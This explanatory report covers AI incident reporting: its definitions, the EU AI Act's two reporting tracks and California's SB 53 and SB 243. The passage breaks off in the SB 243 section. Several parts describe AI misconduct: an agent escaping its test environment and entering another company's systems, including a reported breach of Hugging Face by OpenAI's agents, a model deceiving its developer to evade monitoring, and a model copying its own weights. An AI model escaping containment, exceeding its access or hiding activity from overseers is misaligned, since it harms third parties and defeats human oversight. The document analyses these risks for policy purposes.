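# AI incident reporting for everyday harms and catastrophic near misses

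## What counts as an AI incident, and what a report is for

AI incident reporting means telling an institution, through a formal channel, that an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. The institution can be a regulator, another government agency, the company behind the system, or a group that runs a public database. Other industries have reported incidents for decades. Airlines report collisions, hospitals report severe injuries to patients, and medical device makers report malfunctions. Reporting for AI is new and patchy. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that require certain companies to report certain events, while researchers and volunteers collect incidents from news stories and publish them.

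The basic argument for reporting is that tests before release miss things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons: behaviour that emerges only in real use, attacks, and unplanned uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, argues that even perfectly designed safety policies would let some substantial harms through, so someone has to watch what happens afterwards. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents, point to aviation as the model. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the editors attribute partly to the industry's habit of examining its own failures. They concede that aviation has clear definitions, while people who study AI still disagree about what an AI incident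 is.

### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, borrow a sequence from safety engineering that makes the disagreement easier to follow. It begins with a hazard, a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A model that can write working attack software is a hazard even before its developer releases it. Once the developer releases it to the public, the hazard becomes a hazardous situation, because the model could now do damage. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. In their example, a chatbot makes a political deepfake for a user, and social media platforms take it down before it spreads. The last stage is the harm event, when the damage happens.

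Hazards and situations are conditions, whereas near misses and harm events happen at a particular time. This affects who can report them. Finding a hazard takes deliberate searching, for instance by experts who attack a model to see what it will do. A near miss or harm event leaves traces that a user, bystander or employee might notice without looking.

Near misses make up most of the evidence in fields that collect them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows whether the ratio for AI is similar.

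So should a near miss count as an incident? The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has decided that it should not. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, reserve "AI incident" for an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

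- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda define an "AI hazard" as anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, and they explicitly include near misses. Their definition is therefore wider than Wei and Heim's, because it covers events as well as conditions. The OECD's monitor of news reports still sorts events by Perset and Aranda's definitions of incident and hazard, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

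The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. An allegation is enough, because the editors do not try to establish the facts themselves. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

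The case of the robot and the quick-thinking worker is therefore an incident under the database's definition, a hazard under the OECD's, and a near miss in Wei and Heim's sequence. The choice of definition affects how many incidents are counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, follows the OECD. Under its screening instructions, an event that appeared only in the OECD's monitor was kept only if harm had occurred, so its total would leave out a near miss that no other collection had recorded. The plainest usage, which is also the closest to the OECD's, is "incident" for events that led to harm, "near miss" for events that could have, and "hazard" for any condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

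### Three cases

Three invented cases give an idea of how much ground these words have to cover.

A large employer screens job applications with an AI tool. The tool rejects applicants from one group, say, people over fifty, more often than others with similar qualifications, but no single rejection looks odd.

A disparity in how a tool treats applicants is an incident under the OECD definition if it breaches laws that protect fundamental or labour rights. The definition includes a "series of events", so it can cover harm that builds up over thousands of small decisions. The database classifies cases by the evidence available. Atherton and McGregor treat a consequential decision about an identifiable person or group as an incident, and a statistical disparity with no identifiable decisions behind it as an "issue". The same tool could therefore move from issue to incident if a rejected applicant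 came forward with records of their case.

**The companion chatbot.** A chatbot built for ongoing personal conversation talks with a distressed user for weeks and encourages their self-harm. The user ends up in hospital.

Both definitions make this an incident if the chatbot contributed to the injury. The database's working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which is hard to judge when the person was already in distress. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and found that, for psychological harm, this question can't be answered by looking at a single exchange.

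**The escaped agent.** A developer is testing an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, inside a closed environment. The agent finds a way out and enters another company's systems. Nobody is injured. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the obvious real counterpart, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

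The agent gained unauthorised access, which is enough for Atherton and McGregor to count the event as an incident, although it was a near miss as far as injury goes. Under the OECD definition, the event is an incident if the intrusion caused an organisation financial or reputational damage, which counts as harm to property. If it caused no harm, it is a hazard. If the agent had not got out of the test environment, the database would probably contain no record of the event, because its editors normally leave out failures that stay inside testing.

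### How the cases differ

The hiring tool and the chatbot can harm very large numbers of people. A flaw in a screening tool recurs in every batch of applications. For chatbots, Gomez and colleagues quote OpenAI's own estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate gives a sense of how many people at risk are exposed, but it doesn't measure how many of them a chatbot made worse. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition", meaning that it goes on all the time across a large population, with no clear beginning and no single event to isolate. By comparison, an agent breaking into another company is a rare and distinct event.

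The severity of each case depends on whether one considers the harm that happened or the harm that could have happened. A rejected applicant loses a chance at a job, which is serious for that person but far from an emergency. The chatbot's user could have died. The agent did little damage, but the same abilities could have done a great deal in the network of a hospital or power company. Gomez and colleagues found this difference in one of their test incidents, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. On a five-level scale, they rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm, if anyone had exploited the exposure, at 4 to 5.

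In all three cases, the victim lacks some of the facts that a useful report would need. An applicant sees one rejection and cannot know how the tool treated everyone else, because the pattern appears only in the employer's or the vendor's totals. The chatbot's user has the whole conversation but may not recognise it as harmful while it is going on, and the company that holds the logs does not see what happens in the user's home. The agent's developer has the best view of the third case. The outside company may notice an intruder without suspecting that it was an AI system under test.

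The details also differ in how dangerous or private they are. An employer might dislike publishing its rejection rates, but strangers could do little harm with them once the applicants' names are removed. The chatbot's transcripts contain intimate health information about one person. An exact account of the agent's escape is close to a set of instructions for breaking into a computer system, at least until someone fixes the weakness it used. The escape also blurs the distinction specialists normally draw between safety work, which protects outsiders from an AI system, and security work, which protects the system from outsiders. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, adds that security reports need more information about the attacker. In the invented case the attacker is the AI system itself, so the same event is a safety failure for the developer and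 a security breach for the other company.

### Learning and accountability

People who ask for incident reports usually want them for either learning or accountability. Wei and Heim define learning as using past incidents to improve products and procedures so that future harm is less likely. Accountability means holding someone responsible for past harm, through penalties or orders to put things right, and deterring others from carelessness. After the chatbot case, an engineer who wants to learn would ask which safeguard failed and whether other chatbots share the weakness, while the user's family might ask who will be held responsible.

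Reporting has served each purpose with some success in other fields. The standard example for learning is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. For accountability, Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of US states that required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim write that this was possibly because companies became more careful, but the figure alone does not establish the cause.

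Systems that serve both purposes are rare, mainly because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes.

### Seven design choices

After settling its purpose, the designer of a reporting system has other choices to make. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries where failures can kill, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and rail, and identified seven design choices that every system involves. They then checked which of these choices 30 articles on AI incident reporting had covered. Only three articles covered all seven. Twenty-one did not mention whether reporters could stay anonymous, and 18 did not mention whether reporting would be compulsory. Much of the apparent agreement that AI needs incident reporting is therefore vague about what kind of system it needs.

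Applied to the companion chatbot, the seven dimensions give two quite different systems, depending on the goal.

| Dimension | Options | Chatbot case, for accountability | Chatbot case, for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Decide who answers for the injury | Find out why the safeguards failed |
| Actors | Senders: users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments. Receivers: companies, governments, independent databases | The company, and the user's family, report to a regulator with power to punish | Users, doctors and company staff report to a body without that power |
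| Incident type | Safety; rights; security | Safety | Safety |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Harm event | Near misses too, such as a conversation that a relative interrupted in time |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory for the company | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Open for the company, confidential for the family | Anonymous |
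| Follow-up | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Audit, then a fine or an order | Sharing of lessons among developers |

Real systems don't divide as neatly as these two columns, and Wei and Heim stress that most of the options can be combined. For example, a regulator could require a report within days of a serious injury and also run a voluntary channel for near misses. But the columns do reflect common practice in the industries they studied, where compulsory reporting mostly concerns severe harm and goes to regulators, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for it. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines under such rules, partly because competition makes AI developers reluctant to share technical information.

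The hiring tool case is a rights incident rather than a safety incident like the chatbot case. This difference matters because most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim reviewed do not handle both types. The incident type in the agent case is debatable.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments first say what they want to achieve and then set thresholds to match. If a government wants reports of all three cases, a threshold of physical injury would cover the chatbot but miss the hiring tool and the agent. A threshold low enough to cover every unfair rejection could bring in thousands of reports, making the one about an escaped agent easy to miss. An agency that enforces discrimination law can interpret rejection rates, but it probably has no one on staff who can read an intrusion log. Publication may be the only way for rejected applicants to learn that the tool treats people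 like them differently, but in the agent's case it could show someone else the escape route. Can the three cases share a threshold, a recipient and a rule on secrecy, or does each need its own?

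## The European Union's two reporting tracks

The European Union's AI Act has a single definition of the events that companies must report, but two tracks for reporting them. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, report to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Under the Act, a provider is the organisation that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

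### Four kinds of harm

Both tracks start from the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
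- serious harm to property or the environment

The list is close to the OECD's, and it too requires harm that has already happened. A near miss is not a serious incident.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), released for comment that September, gives the fullest explanation of these terms. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are ordinary failures, such as misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. A provider must report such a failure only if it leads to one of the four harms.

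The threshold for reporting depends on the type of harm. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital and any psychological illness that prevents daily functioning. Damage to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that cannot be reconstructed. A blackout fixed the same day would therefore probably not qualify unless someone was badly hurt. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

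### High-risk systems: reports to national authorities

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, or systems that are part of regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The hiring tool in the earlier example is high-risk. A companion chatbot usually is not, because personal conversation is not a listed area, so this track would produce no report of the user's hospital stay.

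Under the wording reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with the law. The provider doesn't need proof that its system caused the harm. It must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident:

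- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died, with a duty to report as soon as the provider suspects that its system was the cause
- 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement"

There is some room to argue about when these limits start. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that is still unsure about the cause could claim it is not yet aware of one. The words "in any event" before the 15-day limit suggest that lawmakers did not want to allow this.

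A widespread infringement is, roughly, unlawful conduct that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The Commission interprets the two-day limit as applying only if the infringement is also a serious incident. The provider of a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects the same group in three countries at once could therefore have two days to report instead of fifteen.

Article 73 lets the provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, since two days is not long enough to find out why a complicated system failed. The provider then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission would apply this rule to software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files, among other things.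 A company may still patch a dangerous fault the same day if it tells the authorities first.

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority also informs the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body. This matters for the hiring tool because the authority may know very little about discrimination law.

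The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, often sees the harm before the provider. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

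### Indirect harm

Many high-risk systems don't hurt anyone by themselves. They give a result to a person, who then acts on it. The European Commission would count such harm if it would not have occurred without the system's failure, or would probably not have occurred. The draft has four examples:

- A system analyses a medical image incorrectly. A doctor relies on the analysis, makes the wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, and the patient suffers harm.
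- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A credit scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

A person makes a decision in each of these cases, but the provider must still report the incident. This is sensible because a rule limited to direct harm would miss most of the harm that hiring, credit and diagnostic tools can cause.

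However, the draft also excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by the system's users. Harm counts only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It isn't clear whether harm counts when a doctor accepts a bad reading without checking it. The provider could call that an unexpected error. A regulator could answer that busy doctors are bound to rely on a tool that is usually right, and that any provider should foresee this. The draft gives no example to settle the question, although many real cases will depend on it.

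### Violations of rights

The definition in Article 3(49) covers harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment only if it is "serious", but it sets no such threshold for breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. On a literal reading, a provider would have to report every such breach that its system led to, including the unfair rejection of a single applicant.

The Commission rejects this reading. It argues that the item should be interpreted narrowly because Article 73 covers only serious incidents, and because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Under the draft, providers would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights. The draft's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender,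 a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

There are reasonable objections to the Commission's position. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the draft quotes in a footnote, has the same four-part structure but requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the law. EU lawmakers wrote a very similar list without the word "serious", perhaps deliberately. The draft also seems inconsistent, because the refused loan in its examples of indirect harm affects a single borrower. The Commission may have meant that example only to illustrate causation, but a provider reading the draft cannot tell.

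The practical argument for a filter is stronger than the textual one. But under a large-scale threshold, a provider that never compares rejection rates between groups may never become aware of a serious incident.

### Where other laws already require reports

Article 73 is narrower in sectors with their own reporting rules. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider reports deaths and injuries under the medical device rules. The same limit applies to other high-risk systems from the listed sensitive areas if their providers have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law.

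As a result, Article 73 covers much less indirect harm than the Commission's examples seem to suggest. The first example in its list is an injury after a misread scan. Software that reads medical images is normally a medical device, so such an injury would usually be reported to the device regulator and not under Article 73.

The European Commission would apply the same limit to many infrastructure operators and financial firms. Operators in sectors such as energy and water already report under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires faster reporting than the AI Act. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. Financial firms report major computer failures under a separate regulation. In these sectors, Article 73 would cover only discrimination and other violations of rights. In one of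 the draft's examples, a system that decides where to cut electricity during shortages uses a stand-in for household income and repeatedly cuts power to poor areas. In another, an insurance tool infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums.

The two-day limit for infrastructure is hard to fit into this scheme. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission writes that an incident reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. But if the AI systems that run power and water networks fall under the narrower duty, their providers would report only violations of rights, and the two-day limit would rarely apply to the systems most likely to damage a network. The Commission has promised to explain later how the AI Act and sector laws overlap.

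Reporting duties also vary by product. The provider of AI in a lift or toy may have to report the same event twice, under the AI Act and under the product's own law. Cars, aircraft and ships are outside Article 73 because separate laws cover them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from Article 73 as well. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including ones that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

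### When the duty starts

The Digital Omnibus also makes it hard to say when Article 73 takes effect. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change its original date of 2 August 2026, so formally it has applied since then.

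In practice, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems probably has nothing to apply to yet. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until it takes effect, no system legally belongs to the high-risk class whose providers must report. The deployer's duty to pass on serious incidents is also postponed. Reporting will therefore most likely start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union did not state this consequence in the Omnibus, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

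Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of an old, unchanged system are also exempt. For example, if an employer buys a hiring tool in 2027 and still uses it unchanged in 2031, its provider could have no duty to report anything under Article 73. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

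The guidance is also unfinished. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it, but the Commission did not open a consultation on the draft until 26 September, according to the notice in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Comments closed on 7 November. Latham & Watkins told clients in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) to expect a final version that would apply from August 2026, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft is still missing some examples, including the one for medical devices. With the high-risk rules postponed, few providers are likely to need the final text before December 2027.

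### General-purpose models: reports to the AI Office

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's power to enforce the duty to 2 August 2026. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

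The Act's only deadline on this track is "without undue delay". Actual numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Independent experts prepared the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signing gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, while a company that does not sign still has the legal duty and must show compliance some other way. Signatories promise a first report within:

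- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights

A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough. The time limits run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. For example, a developer could read about a suicide in the news and learn months later that the person had been talking to a product built on its model, and the ten days would start only then. To shorten this delay, the Code requires signatories to monitor sources such as media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

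In the companion chatbot case, whether the user's self-harm must be reported depends on the underlying model. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider would have 15 days to report the self-harm after learning of the model's part in it, because the Code explicitly covers mental as well as physical health. Neither track requires a report of the same injury if the chatbot runs on a smaller model.

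#### Cybersecurity breaches

The Code's five-day class covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether by an outsider or by the model itself. This class has no counterpart in Article 3(49), which lists four harms without mentioning cybersecurity and refers only to AI systems, not to models. The Commission has also issued guidelines on how it applies "serious incident" to the providers of these models. Neither the Code nor the guidelines are binding law.

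The escaped agent from the earlier example fits the five-day class well. But if its developer had not signed the Code, the AI Office would have to rely on the Act itself. The developer could then make a serious argument that the intrusion killed nobody, damaged no property and violated no one's rights.

Signatories also have some discretion over what they report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about one security incident, and described the law as not entirely clear on how severe a reportable incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that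 future incidents may not be.

#### What goes into a report

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records. It follows the nine items in the Code. The first report has to cover seven of them:

1. the start and end dates of the incident
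2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The other two take longer. One is a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern from the company's monitoring that is connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Near misses therefore reach the AI Office on this track only as background to an incident that caused harm or to a serious breach.

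Companies note what information is missing and add it later. They send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They may combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the first incident, and they keep the records for at least five years.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that, in the Commission's view, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. It also notices a small flaw in the template. A company may send three or more reports about the same incident, yet there is no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final.

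### One model, one product, two reports

The tracks use the same basic definition and similar deadlines, but they differ in most other respects.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The model's provider |
| Who receives the report | Usually the national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
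| Source of the deadlines | The Act | The voluntary Code; the Act requires only "without undue delay" |
| Irreversible infrastructure disruption | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate class | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is a widespread infringement | 15 days |
| When the time limit starts | When the provider becomes aware of the serious incident | When the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
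| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed date | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Where sector rules apply | Often only infringements of rights | No similar exemption |
| Start | Formally August 2026; in practice probably December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

A single event can require reports under both tracks. Suppose that in 2028 a software vendor sells a new hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk. An employer in Spain discovers that the tool has been rejecting applicants over fifty far more often than younger ones.

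The employer tells the vendor within 24 hours and informs the Spanish authorities. The vendor is the provider of the high-risk system, so it reports to the Spanish market surveillance authority within 15 days. The authority informs the equality body and the Commission. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the equality body can then request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the vendor or the employer if necessary. The applicants take no part in this process, although the Act gives them a separate right to complain.

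The model's provider has its own duty to report to the AI Office if its model helped to cause the discrimination. The cause may instead be bad instructions the vendor wrote for the model, or a scoring rule the vendor added that penalises long careers. To find out, the model's provider would need records of what the tool sent to the model, and perhaps only the vendor or employer has them. The model's provider also has to hear about the problem. Article 73 does not require the vendor to tell it anything, and the European Commission's Code only obliges the model's provider to make reporting channels known and monitor public sources.

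The result could be two reports, sent to different offices weeks or months apart, that give different accounts of the cause. The Commission could match them, because national authorities must notify it of every serious incident and the AI Office is part of the Commission. But the Code's nine items do not include a reference to a related report under Article 73, so someone would have to notice the connection.

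The route is simpler if one company makes both the model and the hiring tool. Under the Digital Omnibus, that company sends its Article 73 report to the AI Office as well, within the same time limits. The AI Office passes the information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the applicants live. High-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines follow the same route. Exceptions to this route include AI in regulated products, AI for critical infrastructure, and some systems for police, courts and banks.

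The rules produce their strangest result for medical products, where the company furthest from the patient may be the only one to report a death under the AI Act. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, legally a medical device, that another company built on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The tool misses a tumour and the patient dies. The device's manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules, but the AI Act requires no report from it unless fundamental rights are also at stake. The model's provider has ten days to report to the AI Office if it has signed the Code and learns of its model's part in the death.

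## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California passed two laws on AI incidents in the autumn of 2025. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers catastrophes that the most capable models might cause, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots and suicide. The reports the two laws require have almost nothing in common, whereas the European Union bases both of its reporting tracks on one list of harms.

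| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Operators of companion chatbot platforms |
| What they report | Each critical safety incident | The year's total of referrals to crisis services, and the operator's safety protocols |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency | Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the public health department |
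| Timing | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Once a year from July 2027 |
| What the state releases | A yearly summary with anonymised totals | Data from the operators' reports |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, up to $1 million per violation | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injures |

New York and Illinois have since copied SB 53, with a much shorter deadline.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

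SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer of such a model must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
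- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. On the natural reading, a cyberattack by an AI agent that injures nobody is reportable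 as a catastrophe only if the property damage exceeds $1 billion.

Deception is the only item on SB 53's list that requires no actual harm. The law leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, which excludes much of the deception that safety researchers find by testing for it. The deception must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the model's developer is the first to judge whether it does.

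If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably have no duty to tell California, because of the injury requirement. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft to the AI Office within five days. California's legislators did consider other kinds of damage. SB 53's whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, in which the item on weights also includes damage to property, but the reporting duty uses the narrower definition.

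The escaped agent in the earlier example would be hard to fit into any of the four items. Nobody was injured, nobody took the model's weights, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The break-in would count only if the agent had deceived its developer, for instance by hiding its activity from monitoring software, and the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In California's view, the Hugging Face breach was not reportable.

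### Reports and penalties under SB 53

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority that can deal with it, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state's reporting form has to ask for four things:

1. the date of the incident
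2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short, plain description
4. whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model

Members of the public can use the same channel. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The European Code of Practice calls for far more, including root cause analysis and regular updates. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the state laws for requiring developers to report an incident without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Under SB 53, an agency that receives a truthful paragraph about a loss of control has no right to the logs that would explain it.

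The form's fourth question reflects a concern with what companies do before release. Developers often use their strongest models internally for months, so a serious failure could happen where no customer would see it. SB 53 therefore adds a second, confidential channel for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries cover what incident reporting calls hazards. The state could learn of a dangerous capability from them before anything goes wrong, but only if the company chose to assess it.

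Penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents. If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. It may pass the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. It must also produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's list of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The first summary could be very short because the threshold for developers to report is high.

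### Companion chatbots under SB 243

As enacted, California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, some video game characters, and simple voice assistants. The definition does not depend on how a company markets its product, so a general chatbot such as ChatGPT might qualify. However, a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted general-use models with platforms such as Replika and Character.ai, which their makers sell explicitly as companions. If the law were read to cover only products sold as companions, it would leave out some of the most widely used chatbots.

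Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Among other things, the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, operators must send the Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with:

- the number of these referral notifications in the previous calendar year
- the protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
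- the protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding with content about suicidal thoughts or actions
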